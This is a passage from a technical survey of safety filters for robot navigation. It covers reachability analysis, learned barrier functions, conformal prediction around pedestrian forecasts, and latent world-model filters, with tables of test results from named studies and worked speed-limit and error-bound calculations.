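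| Sensor and planner | Full computation (s) | Old values reused (s) | Old values reused, local update (s) | States excluded unnecessarily by local update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, random-tree planner | 45.7 | 26.3 | 0.60 | 0.52% |
| Camera, spline planner | 51.7 | 12.5 | 0.90 | 0.51% |
| Laser scanner, random-tree planner | 21.1 | 6.1 | 1.11 | 0.29% |
| Laser scanner, spline planner | 25.3 | 3.8 | 1.16 | 0.24% |

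The car reached its goal without a collision in every combination of sensor, planner and update method. The filter intervened more often with the camera, whose narrow view left more unseen space beside the car.

Bajcsy and colleagues then applied the filter to a learned planner, which uses a neural network to choose the robot's next position from a colour image. In a simulation built from scans of real buildings, the robot had to pass through a narrow hallway and then a doorway. Without the filter, it got through the hallway but drove into the door, which blocked most of its view. With the filter, it turned on the spot near the door, saw more of the room and drove through. Turning best preserved the safety margin, and the new view enlarged the safe set, even though the filter has no reward for exploration.

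The planner also drove a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, through a cluttered room. The robot hit a chair without the filter and reached the goal with it. Bajcsy and colleagues show only one path for each case, so the test provides little evidence about failure rates. Because live mapping was slow and inaccurate, they mapped the room beforehand and gave the filter only the part of the map within the camera's current view. The test therefore left out most of the mapping errors that a robot in a new building would face.

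The proof also rules out such errors by assuming a static world, an exactly known robot position and sensors that make no mistakes within their range. Sensor mistakes are especially serious because M(t) combines all past readings, so one false "free" reading is permanent. Suppose each scan has a one in 1,000 chance of marking a glass door as free, independently of the others. After 1,000 scans, the map has a 63% chance of showing the door as free space. Practical mapping software weighs many readings together, which makes such errors rarer but also allows a spot marked free to be marked as an obstacle again. The safe set can then shrink, and an earlier safe set may no longer be safe.

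### The speed limit set by sensor range

If unseen space counts as an obstacle, a car needs a speed limit even on an empty road. Let R be the distance it can see and τ the delay between a scan and the response of the brakes. The car travels vτ metres during the delay and v²/(2a) metres while braking at a deceleration a, and it has to stop within the road it has seen:

v²/(2a) + vτ ≤ R, or v ≤ √(a²τ² + 2aR) − aτ

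| Distance seen R (m) | Deceleration a (m/s²) | Delay τ (s) | Speed limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.2 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.2 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.2 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 6.1 |

Doubling the range raises the limit by only 44%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The last row could describe a car approaching a blind corner, where R is the length of road in view, not the sensor's rated range. A designer who knows only that the brakes deliver between 3 and 5 m/s² has to use the second row, so uncertainty about the car lowers the speed limit further than limited visibility alone would.

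The third row shows how a slow computation lowers the speed limit. The local updates took about one second each. If each update starts only when the previous one has finished, the safe set in use can rest on a scan that is two seconds old, and the limit falls to 7.3 m/s. The filter of Bajcsy and colleagues enforces these limits without having them programmed in. A car going too fast for the road it has scanned is outside W(t), so the filter brakes before the car reaches that speed.

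### Networks that read the current scan

Another way to save time is to do the reachability computations before deployment. The designer generates many random scenes, computes the value function for each, and trains a neural network to predict it from a sensor scan. Weekly and Bayen's solver already handles three-variable models in milliseconds on a workstation, so networks are most useful for larger models and weaker onboard computers.

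Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, train such a network for a four-legged robot. They model the robot as a simple vehicle with a position and a heading, and treat everything the model leaves out, including slipping feet, as a disturbance. The network receives the robot's state, 100 laser distances and two disturbance bounds, one for position and one for heading. Its training data came from 1,000 scenes with up to ten round obstacles each. Because the disturbance bounds are inputs, the filter can become more or less cautious during operation without a new reachability computation.

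The robot estimates the bounds from its recent motion. It predicts where its commands over the last two seconds should have taken it, compares this with its measured position, and divides the error by two seconds. It collects these estimates over a further two seconds and discards the highest and lowest tenth. The bound is the mean of the rest plus two standard deviations.

This procedure filters out brief measurement noise but responds slowly. Suppose a robot walks from a floor with perfect grip onto one where it slips at a constant rate. With these settings, the bound covers about 8% of the slip after half a second, 36% after one second and 96% after two. At 1 m/s, the robot has walked 2 m on the slippery floor by then. Lin and colleagues name this delay as one cause of the remaining collisions.

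They also correct the network's errors with a conformal margin. Using ten million calibration points, they find that the network overestimates the safety value by more than 0.49 m in at most 1% of cases, so the filter takes over when the predicted value falls to 0.49 m. Reducing the 1% to 0.1% would require a margin of 0.99 m. The chance that the 1% claim is wrong is at most one in a trillion, but this applies only to new points from the same validation data, which contain just 100 scenes, and not to buildings unlike those scenes.

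In hardware tests, a Unitree Go1 robot had to walk through a maze of walls and round obstacles. Lin and colleagues combined several planners and walking controllers in five ways and ran each combination ten times on a normal floor and ten times with an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle. Two of the five combinations used a planner that simply headed for the goal and ignored obstacles. The totals are:

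| Floor | Filter | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 19 of 50 | 31 | 0 |
| Normal | Learned filter | 47 of 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Slippery | None | 2 of 50 | 48 | 0 |
| Slippery | Learned filter | 40 of 50 | 9 | 1 |

One of the controllers was also tested with a filter designed specifically for it. That filter succeeded in nine of ten runs on the normal floor but only two of ten on the slippery one, where the new filter succeeded in eight.

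Simulations with randomly placed obstacles show that the filter needs both the disturbance estimate and the margin. With the planner that ignores obstacles, the robot reached the goal in 20% of 100 runs without a filter, 21% with a filter that lacked the disturbance estimate, 45% with one that lacked the margin, and 91% with the complete filter. The complete filter also slowed the robot from an average of 1.70 to 1.04 m/s in successful runs.

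The margin is too large for narrow spaces. In a corridor 1 m wide, no point is more than 0.5 m from a wall, so a filter with a threshold of 0.49 m is in control almost all the time. In their corridor demonstrations, Lin and colleagues removed the margin and ignored all laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. The calibration result does not apply to those runs.

The network also treats hidden space differently from the filter of Bajcsy and colleagues. It learns from value functions that account for every obstacle in a scene, including those hidden from the scanner. When several training scenes fit the same scan, training on squared error pushes the prediction towards the average of their values. If a state has a value of 2 m in half of these scenes and −1 m in the other half, where a hidden obstacle makes a collision unavoidable, the average is 0.5 m. This is just above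 the threshold, so the filter that uses the prediction would treat the state as safe.

### Distance minus a learned correction

An unrestricted network can even classify a point inside a visible obstacle as safe. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, removes this particular error through the form of the prediction. The value function V is the smallest safety margin from now on, so it can never exceed the margin ℓ at this moment, which here is the distance to the nearest obstacle and is negative inside one. V therefore equals ℓ minus some correction that is zero or positive. The filter calculates ℓ directly from the scan and uses a network only for the correction r̂:

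ĥ(x) = ℓ(x) − r̂(x), with r̂(x) ≥ 0

The network's last operation is ln(1 + eᶻ), which is positive for every z. Inside a visible obstacle, ℓ is negative, so ĥ is also negative and the state counts as unsafe. This holds for any network weights, even random ones.

The form does not guarantee that some controller can keep the system within the set of states with ĥ ≥ 0. For a car at 10 m/s with brakes that deliver 5 m/s², the correct r is the braking distance, 10 m. If the gap is 8 m and the network predicts an r of 7 m, ĥ is 1 m and the car counts as safe, although it can no longer stop in time. The design ensures that the network cannot cancel out a detected obstacle, but the network can still underestimate how early the car has to react.

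Derajić also does not treat unseen space as an obstacle. The method assumes instead that new obstacles appear only near the edge of the sensing window, and that the robot can still avoid them when they do. If the window extends ρ metres from the robot and the robot receives a scan every Δt seconds, the condition is

ρ − vΔt > β

where β is the distance the machine needs to avoid an obstacle. For a car that brakes, β is v²/(2a), and the condition is the speed limit derived above, with a strict inequality. The filter of Bajcsy and colleagues enforces that limit during operation, whereas here the designer has to check it beforehand.

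The more optimistic assumption lets a robot make turns that extend beyond its window. One of Derajić's test robots drove at a constant 1 m/s and could turn by at most 0.5 radians per second, so its tightest circle had a radius of 2 m. Its window extended 3 m in each direction, so a full circle starting at the centre would always leave the window, and a filter that treated everything outside as solid would forbid it. With 20 scans a second, the left side of the condition is 2.95 m, which is more than the distance of about 2 m needed to turn away from a flat wall. However, Derajić notes that an inner corner, such as one between two shelves, can require more distance than the window allows.

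Under this assumption the safe set can also shrink when a new scan arrives. Even if the robot could avoid each newly seen obstacle separately, it may not be able to avoid them all, for example if one requires a left turn and another a right turn. The filter therefore has to check after each scan that the robot is still inside the new set. An obstacle that stays hidden behind another until the robot is close violates the assumption.

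### Tests in static environments

Derajić uses two networks to make the filter fast. A large network takes the scan as input and outputs the roughly 3,600 weights of a small network, which the controller can query many times before the next scan arrives. The large network takes about 2 milliseconds per scan, compared with one to two seconds for a numerical solution on the same hardware.

The dissertation's first method used this pair of networks without the distance formula, to predict the set in which a planner's path has to end. On validation scans for a simple car model, the network classified 1.6% of all states as safe although the numerical solution classified them as unsafe. Derajić then tested the method on a delivery robot driving at constant speed among ten arrangements of obstacles. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten:

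| Planner | 0.5 s lookahead | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance limit only | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Limit on how fast the distance may shrink | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Learned set at the end of the path | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The other planners failed at short lookaheads because the robot could not stop. At 0.5 m/s, a one-second plan covers half a metre, but the robot needed about 2 m to turn away from a wall. The learned set contains information about what happens after the plan ends.

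The distance-minus-correction filter came later and acted on the output of the planner that used only a distance limit. With a one-second lookahead, this planner succeeded in two of ten new hardware runs without the filter and in all ten with it. The planner with the learned end set succeeded in seven of ten.

In simulation, Derajić tested the filter on a drone with a controller that ignored obstacles. Each test had 200 scenes:

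| Filter | Obstacle size as in training | New obstacle sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance minus learned correction | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Network without the distance formula | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| Hand-tuned barrier function | 58.5% | 45.0% |

Both learned filters clearly outperformed the hand-tuned one but differed little from each other in these tests. The differences were two and four scenes out of 200, and the network without the distance formula also completed all ten hardware runs. The guarantee about visible obstacles removes a possible error, but that error apparently caused few of the failures.

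During a hardware run, ĥ sometimes dropped slightly below zero, meaning the robot had left its predicted safe set. It did not collide, because the software had enlarged every obstacle by a margin. When no input satisfied the barrier condition, the filter could violate the condition at a penalty, and the argument that the robot stays in the set does not cover those cases.

### Keeping a way back

Some robots also use up a resource as they explore. A drone without satellite navigation can estimate its position from camera images, but the error grows until it recognises a landmark. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) extends gatekeeper, the filter that searches for the latest safe moment to switch to a backup, to cover this case. The amount used, b, must never exceed a budget B. It grows at a known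 rate and returns to a fixed value whenever the vehicle is in a renewal area, such as the surroundings of a landmark.

The filter accepts a path only if it stays inside the known free space, keeps b at or below B, and ends in a known renewal area where the vehicle can remain indefinitely. Otherwise, as in the original gatekeeper, the vehicle continues on the last accepted path. That path stays valid because the known free space and renewal areas only grow, so the vehicle neither hits an obstacle nor exceeds its budget.

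Suppose the drone's position error is 1 m at a landmark, grows by 0.05 m per second, and must not exceed 10 m. The drone can fly for 180 seconds between landmarks, so it has to turn back after 90 seconds if it finds no new one. If it discovers another landmark 40 seconds ahead just before turning, it can continue, because it will arrive about 130 seconds after leaving the first.

An algorithm called ReRoot plans the way back by growing a tree of paths from each known renewal area through the free space, so that each point in the tree has a route back that uses as little of the budget as possible. A poor route makes the drone turn back earlier than necessary, but it cannot make the drone unsafe, because the filter checks the complete path before accepting it.

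The proof assumes that the vehicle follows its accepted path exactly and that the designer knows how fast the resource runs out. It limits the position error to B but does not enlarge the obstacles by that amount. If a drone's true position may be 10 m from its estimate, the designer has to account for this distance when defining free space.

### Proofs and measurements

The four methods prove quite different things:

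| Method | Unseen space | What the proof covers | What only tests support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajcsy and colleagues | Counts as an obstacle | No collisions, given perfect sensing, a static world and bounded disturbances | Behaviour with imperfect maps |
| Cherenson and colleagues | Accepted paths may not enter it | No collisions and no exceeded budget, given exact path following | How much of the mission the vehicle completes |
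| Lin and colleagues | The network infers it from training scenes | A limit on how often the network overestimates safety by more than 0.49 m, for data like the calibration data | Avoiding collisions |
| Derajić | Contains no obstacle that will appear too late to avoid | Visible obstacles are never in the predicted safe set | Staying in the predicted safe set and avoiding collisions |

The two methods with proofs against collisions have the least evidence from real sensors, while the learned filters have more hardware results but much weaker proofs. The hardware tests were small, and a learned filter's reliability can depend heavily on conditions, as the nine collisions in 50 runs on the slippery floor show.

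A designer can use a learned filter without relying on it for the safety guarantee. The designer treats the filter as part of the nominal controller and adds shielding or gatekeeper, restricted to confirmed free space, as a final check. An error in the network can then slow the robot or stop it unnecessarily, but it cannot cause a collision as long as the map, the braking model and the assumption of a static world are correct.

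## Moving obstacles and other agents

The proofs for static maps relied on confirmed free space staying free, so an old safe set remained valid while the robot computed a new one. This assumption fails when obstacles move, because a person can step into a space that the robot's sensors marked as free a second earlier. If people walk at up to 2 m/s, a spot is sure to stay free for the next second only if it is more than 2 m from the nearest person and from any hidden area that someone could walk out of. The safe set can therefore shrink between two scans and leave the robot outside it.

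Stopping does not guarantee a robot's safety when obstacles can move. In one of Derajić's tests, the modelled robot can stop instantly, so it could avoid any static obstacle by stopping. But the moving obstacles travel at 1 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and can run into it. Some designers count a collision as a failure only if the robot was moving at the time. Under that definition, braking works as a backup manoeuvre again, but other people have to avoid the stationary robot.

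### The cost of worst-case prediction

The simplest worst-case forecast assumes a person can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction. After t seconds, the person can be anywhere in a disc of radius 2t metres. The table compares the area of this disc with the areas from two narrower forecasts. One assumes the robot knows the person's current velocity and that acceleration stays below 1 m/s², which gives a radius of t²/2 metres. The other has an error of at most 1 m.

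| Time ahead (s) | Any direction at up to 2 m/s (m²) | Acceleration up to 1 m/s² (m²) | Error up to 1 m (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 2 | 50 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 113 | 64 | 3 |

One person in the middle of a 10 m square room rules out everything except the corners after three seconds. The acceleration limit helps a lot over one second but much less over three.

These areas apply to a robot that commits to a whole path in advance. A reachability game is less restrictive because the robot can respond to each of the other agent's moves. But in open space, a person who is faster than the robot and can turn instantly will always catch it, so no state is safe even in the game. A worst-case guarantee against a faster agent therefore needs a further limit on how that agent moves.

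### The freezing robot problem

If the predicted regions cover every route, the planner finds no safe path, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) introduced the term "freezing robot" for this problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that more certain forecasts of each person's path are not enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. If people walk towards a 0.7 m wide robot shoulder to shoulder, with gaps of 0.5 m between them, the robot finds no way through even if it knows every path exactly. In practice people make room for each other, but a forecast that treats each person separately leaves this out. In one of Trautman's runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

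Trautman's method predicts the movements of the robot and the people jointly, assuming that they all help to avoid collisions. In 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria, a planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the most complete cooperative planner. The cooperative planner performed about as well as human remote operators in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. These results show that cooperation matters in real crowds, but they do not provide a worst-case guarantee, and the forecast is least reliable for someone who hasn't noticed the robot.

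### Limits on how obstacles move

A designer can use physical limits or traffic rules to narrow the predicted motion of other agents while keeping a worst-case guarantee. For example, assuming that oncoming cars stay in their lane removes most of the road from their predicted regions. These assumptions become part of the operational design domain, so the guarantee does not cover an oncoming driver who drifts out of the lane.

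Derajić's first method for moving obstacles assumes that they keep a constant velocity. A network takes two predicted maps of the distance to the obstacles, 0.4 seconds apart, and outputs the set in which the robot's planned path must end. In simulation, six obstacles reversed direction at the edges of the test area, which violated the assumption. With a half-second lookahead, the robot still succeeded in 76% of 100 scenes, compared with 33% for a planner that only checked distances. On hardware, it avoided one or two crossing pedestrians in all ten trials, while three other planners succeeded in four, seven and seven.

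This method needed value functions for 40,000 training scenes, which took about 20 hours to compute. Derajić's second method considers one robot and one pedestrian at a time, in coordinates that move with the robot. A collision then means that the pedestrian is within 0.8 m of the origin. Because this failure set is fixed, a single reachability computation, which took about ten seconds, covers every encounter with a pedestrian of the assumed type.

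For the ground robot, the computation uses four variables: two for the pedestrian's relative position, one for relative heading and one for speed. The robot drives at 0.25 to 1 m/s. The pedestrian walks at up to 1.2 m/s but turns by at most 0.35 radians per second, so the tightest circle the pedestrian can walk at full speed has a radius of 3.4 m. Without the turning limit, the pedestrian could always catch the slower robot, and there would be no safe set.

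### Combining the pairs

At run time, a small network computes a barrier value hᵢ for each pedestrian, again as the distance minus a learned correction. The filter combines these values with a smooth minimum of the kind described earlier for several obstacles:

h = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(−βhᵢ)

A state that counts as safe under h also counts as safe for every pair. With 15 pedestrians and Derajić's β = 4, h can be up to 0.68 m lower than the smallest hᵢ.

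The barrier condition must include the pedestrians' motion, because h changes as they move, even when the robot stands still. Derajić uses their measured velocities instead of the worst possible ones. This adds no risk if the value function is exact, because it already ensures the robot has a suitable response to every permitted pedestrian movement. But the value function is learned and the velocity estimates are noisy, so this holds only approximately.

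In simulation, Derajić compared the ground robot with four planners and a drone with two hand-designed barriers. Each setting had 100 scenes, and the pedestrians made no attempt to avoid the robot. The table shows approximate success rates:

| Robot | Pedestrians | Combined pairwise barriers | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | 5 | 95% | 90% |
| Ground robot | 15 | 82% | 64% |
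| Drone | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Drone | 20 | 91% | 79% |

The advantage grew with the size of the crowd. Part of it may come from faster updates, since the ground robot's filter ran 250 times a second and the planners ran 20 times a second. The ground robot could not stop, so its test measures collision avoidance but not freezing.

The hardware evidence is more limited. In the run Derajić describes, a delivery robot avoided pedestrians, but h briefly fell below zero and only the extra margin around each person prevented contact. In a single scenario, a small drone flew among five others without colliding, while both hand-designed barriers led to a collision.

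### Why pairwise safety need not give joint safety

Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s is in a long, narrow corridor, and a person 5 m away is walking towards it at 1 m/s. The robot can retreat at the same speed indefinitely, so the pairwise value is 5 m. If a second person approaches at 1 m/s from 5 m away on the other side, that pairwise value is also 5 m, and the combined value with β = 4 is 4.8 m. But if both people keep walking, they will reach the robot within five seconds no matter how it moves.

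The smooth minimum cannot detect this, because each pairwise value is computed as if the robot were free to use its best escape from that one person. A joint computation would detect it but is far too large. Derajić's grid for one pedestrian has 1.28 million points, and a grid of the same resolution for two would have about 1.6 trillion.

Derajić names such traps as a possible cause of the failures in dense crowds. Other possible causes are pedestrians who turned more sharply than assumed or came into view too late. The robot detected people only within 3.3 m. When a robot and a pedestrian approach each other at a combined 2.2 m/s, the pedestrian reaches the 0.8 m collision radius 1.1 seconds after detection.

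### Set-valued estimates of obstacle motion

Derajić's filter assumes accurate measurements of each obstacle's position and velocity. Matias and Silvestre (2026), in *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions*, assume only that the measurement errors and the obstacle's inputs stay within known bounds. Their filter works in four steps:

1. At each measurement, compute a set that must contain the obstacle.
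2. Predict how this set moves and grows until the next measurement.
3. Turn the moving set into a barrier function by solving a convex optimisation problem.
4. Merge the barriers of all obstacles with a smooth minimum and apply the usual quadratic program.

They describe each set as a constrained convex generator, which has the form

{Gξ + c : Aξ = b, ξ ∈ C}

where C is built from simple convex shapes such as boxes and balls. Suppose a position sensor places a person inside a square and a speed limit places the same person inside a disc. The person must be where the two overlap, a shape that is neither a polygon nor an ellipse. A constrained convex generator can represent the overlap exactly, while a polygon or an ellipse would have to enclose some extra space. The same representation can enlarge an obstacle by the robot's shape, so the filter can treat the robot as a point.

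The third step is the main contribution, because the description above does not directly provide a function whose sign differs inside and outside the obstacle.

The sets stay small because the filter looks ahead only to the next measurement. With a measurement every 0.1 seconds, a person moving at up to 2 m/s adds 0.2 m to the radius, compared with 6 m over three seconds. However, Matias and Silvestre's definition of a barrier places no limit on the control input. A real robot may need a second or more to stop, and its filter has to cover everywhere the obstacle could go in that time. The method also requires linear obstacle dynamics, and the tests are simulations.

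### Forecasts with conformal regions

Statistical methods use measured forecast errors instead of assumed limits on motion. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) puts conformal regions around predicted human movements near an industrial robot. Their median volume was 7.6 times smaller than with the constant-velocity model in the safety standard ISO 13855, and the actual movement fell outside the region for about one prediction in 6,000. The conformal versions met a target of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, but a version that assumed Gaussian errors did not.

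The stated coverage holds only if the regions are used as computed. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) clips its regions so that the robot can still find a route, and acknowledges that this removes the coverage guarantee. As with other per-step guarantees, the risks at each step add up along a path. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves the corresponding union bound.

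Large regions can also bring back freezing. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating planning from checking. The planner treats the regions as penalties, so it always returns a path. A second step accepts the path only if it keeps the required distance from every region. If it fails, the software tests a set of slower, turning and braking paths, and if none passes, the robot brakes anyway.

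The theorem limits the share of steps on which the robot comes too close to someone. The limit is the sum of the target miss rate, the share of steps on which the software missed a pedestrian or had no approved path, and a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. The theorem therefore guarantees little in crowds where these failures are common. The last term also shrinks very slowly. If the tuning constant C_sat is 1, the term is 0.23 after 1,000 steps and reaches 0.1 only after 6.6 million.

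The simulations show how much the size of the regions matters. In one test, eight pedestrians walked in random directions through an area 10 m square, and Guo and colleagues changed only the rule that adjusts the regions:

| Rule for adjusting the regions | Reached goal in time | Collided | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adaptive conformal | 20% | 10% | 58.6 |
| Proportional | 100% | 20% | 29.5 |
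| Proportional and integral (CoCoNav) | 100% | 20% | 28.8 |

The standard rule repeatedly produced infinite regions, which left the planner without a solution. With the other two rules, the regions stayed finite and the robot kept moving, but it collided more often. A run with a collision could still count as reaching the goal, so the 100% figure does not mean that every run was safe.

The collision rates are also uncertain because the main comparison used only ten runs per setting. In that comparison, CoCoNav collided in 10% of runs with the same crowd type and size. *TASC* (2026), which also studies robots in crowds, simulates 10,000 runs for each crowd size, enough to estimate the rates to within one percentage point. It counts a run as a success only if there was no contact, and it reports timeouts separately as a sign of freezing.

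### When people react to the robot

People's reactions to a robot can break the exchangeability that conformal coverage needs. Suppose a robot initially keeps well away from people, so they walk almost straight and are easy to predict. Because its prediction errors are small, the robot shrinks its margin and passes closer. People then start to swerve, and the earlier errors are no longer a reliable guide to the new ones. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift and recalibrates repeatedly as the robot's behaviour changes. In simulations with two or three agents, this raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

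Recalibration alone always describes the previous plan. The extra margin in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, described earlier, also covers the next change in the plan. But that change depends on the new margin, so the method has to solve for both together. Let r be the present radius of the predicted region, q the radius that the latest data support, and κ a bound on how far people's paths can shift for each metre of change in the radius. If q is smaller than r, the new radius is

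r_new = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

With r = 2 m, q = 1 m and κ = 0.25, the radius shrinks by 0.8 m, to 1.2 m instead of 1 m. The extra 0.2 m covers people's reaction to this change.

In a simulated test, a pedestrian moved away from a car, but the forecast did not account for this reaction. With a radius of about 0.54 m from a single calibration, coverage fell to nearly zero, against a target of 90%. The iterative method kept coverage at the target, with a radius that settled near 0.78 m. Low coverage did not necessarily mean collisions, because the unpredicted movement was away from the car.

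Besides the bound on people's reactions, the method needs a safe starting radius and enough runs after each update (1,000 in this test). The proof that the radius settles requires κ below one third. A second test, with drones, used κ = 0.6, so the proof did not apply, but the radius still fell from 8 m to about 1 m. Every method in the drone test avoided collisions, including those without the correction, because the other drones had learned to keep their distance.

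A robot can also plan to influence people. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (2024) compares three safe controllers in 1,000 simulated trials with a person who responds to the robot. One guards against the worst case, one relies on a forecast that ignores the robot's influence on the person, and one plans with that influence. The worst-case controller had the lowest collision rate, 1.4%, and reached a goal within 15 seconds in 97.0% of trials. The controller that planned with its influence had a similar collision rate, completed the most trials, and was 24% faster than the forecast-based one.

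With only one person nearby, the worst-case controller therefore failed to finish in only 3% of trials, so it rarely showed the freezing that occurs in crowds. Its collisions also show that some condition for a worst-case guarantee did not hold, because an exact controller that starts in its safe set would never collide with a person who stays within the assumed limits. The advantage of using influence is harder to generalise, because the simulated person was designed to be open to it, and real people may respond differently to a robot's movements.

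## Safety judged from camera images and learned world models

The crowd filters used each pedestrian's position and velocity, which a robot with only a camera has to infer from pixels. Schoellig and colleagues note that many learning-based control methods assume direct measurements of the state, and that learning from sensor outputs alone is particularly challenging. A designer can estimate the state from the image and add a safety margin for estimation error. Alternatively, the robot can judge safety from a learned summary of the image without estimating the state.

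### A margin for perception error

Suppose the estimate x̂ is never more than ε away from the true state x. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, calculate how much this error must tighten a barrier condition:

∇h(x̂) · f(x̂, u) ≥ −α(h(x̂)) + ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖)

L₂ bounds how quickly the input's effect on h changes with the state, and L₁ does the same for the remaining terms. An input that passes this test at x̂ satisfies the ordinary barrier condition at every state within ε of x̂, including the true state. Finding the closest permitted input is still a convex problem, so standard solvers can handle it.

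For the robot at the wall, without drift, L₂ is zero and L₁ is γ, so the condition becomes u ≥ −γ(x̂ − ε). With ε = 0.2 m, the robot stops at an estimated distance of 0.2 m. Its true distance is then between 0 and 0.4 m, so it may stop as far from the wall as twice the error bound. If the error is too large to determine which inputs raise h, there may be no permitted input.

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, with a perception model trained on 800 images. The vehicle left the safe set under an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside under the robust one with ε = 0.2. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above ε, so strictly the theorem doesn't cover that run.

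Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) add the same margin to a backup barrier in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*. In simulation with a position error of 0.4 m, the vehicle left the safe set after three seconds with the ordinary filter but stayed inside with the robust one. They also ran the first hardware experiment with this kind of barrier, on a Segway with a stereo camera.

### Why the error bound is hard to justify

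Dean and colleagues give an error bound for estimators that rely on nearby training examples:

error ≤ Lr + σ/√n

Here n is the number of training states within a distance r of the present one, L describes how quickly the estimate's error can grow with distance, and σ reflects noise in the training data. With L = 1, r = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, four such training states guarantee an error of at most 0.10, but lowering that bound to 0.06 takes a hundred. The training data must be this dense throughout the safe set, and the number of neighbourhoods to fill grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

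Neural networks rarely come with a bound on their worst-case error. Dean and colleagues point out that machine learning usually analyses the average error, whereas a safety proof requires a limit on the error at every point. A network with an average error of 5 cm may still be off by 2 m on one image.

The theory also assumes that each state always produces the same image, which is true for a fixed virtual camera in an unchanging scene but not when the surroundings change. If a robot is 2 m from a wall in another building, its camera records a different image, and the old training pairs no longer describe how images relate to distances. A conformal margin doesn't avoid this problem, because it needs calibration images from the new surroundings.

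*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) presents a robust barrier controller that can be built without knowing the size of the state estimation error beforehand, and demonstrates it in simulation. This helps when the error is moderate but unknown. However, a controller that acts only on the estimated state cannot steer around an obstacle that the perception system has missed entirely.

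### Reachability inside a world model

Some failures are hard to define even with a perfect state estimate. A designer can derive a rule for when a cup of water will spill. Under a steady acceleration a, the surface tilts by arctan(a/9.8), so a cup with a radius of 4 cm, filled to 1 cm below the rim, spills at about 2.5 m/s². Sloshing after a sudden start lowers this limit. There is no such formula for an open bag of sweets, although anyone can see in a picture whether sweets have fallen out.

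Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a filter from such pictures:

1. An encoder turns camera images and the robot's own sensor readings into a list of numbers z, the latent state.
2. A second network learns from recordings to predict the next latent state from z and the robot's action. Together, the two networks form a world model.
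3. A classifier ℓ(z) learns from labelled images to be positive for safe scenes and negative for failures.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns a value function V(z) and a safety policy, using only runs simulated in the world model.
5. During operation, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action leads to. It passes the action if V is above a threshold there and otherwise applies the safety policy.

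Step 4 uses the condition

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)]}

where z′ is the predicted next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes the learning problem well behaved. E averages over the model's predictions, so this filter does not guard against the worst disturbance.

Discounting also makes V overstate safety when a failure is distant. If ℓ is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 afterwards, V is 1 − 2γᵏ when the failure is k steps away. With γ = 0.95, V is still positive 14 steps before the failure, which is about a second at 15 decisions per second. A threshold above zero makes the filter act earlier.

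On a simulated car with three state variables, the image-based safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where this was possible, compared with 246 for a policy trained on the true state. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not knock over. The filter cut the failure rate from 36% to 20% over 50 runs. In one recorded failure, V turned negative halfway through, when the blocks started to tip, while the classifier's output changed only once they had fallen.

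The hardware test used a Franka arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. The latent state had about 98,000 numbers, far too many for grid-based methods. The filter learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 with spills. A deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The improvement is substantial, but with only 15 runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be as high as 51% at 95% confidence.

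The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented these bags much like the Skittles bags, but the prediction network had not learned how they move. They acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine. The filter can also prevent only failures that the world model can predict, so someone has to record failures first.

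*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies this kind of filter to a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with the computation running on an external graphics card. It shows the robot avoiding obstacles with a camera-only filter before and after fine-tuning.

### What the encoder leaves out

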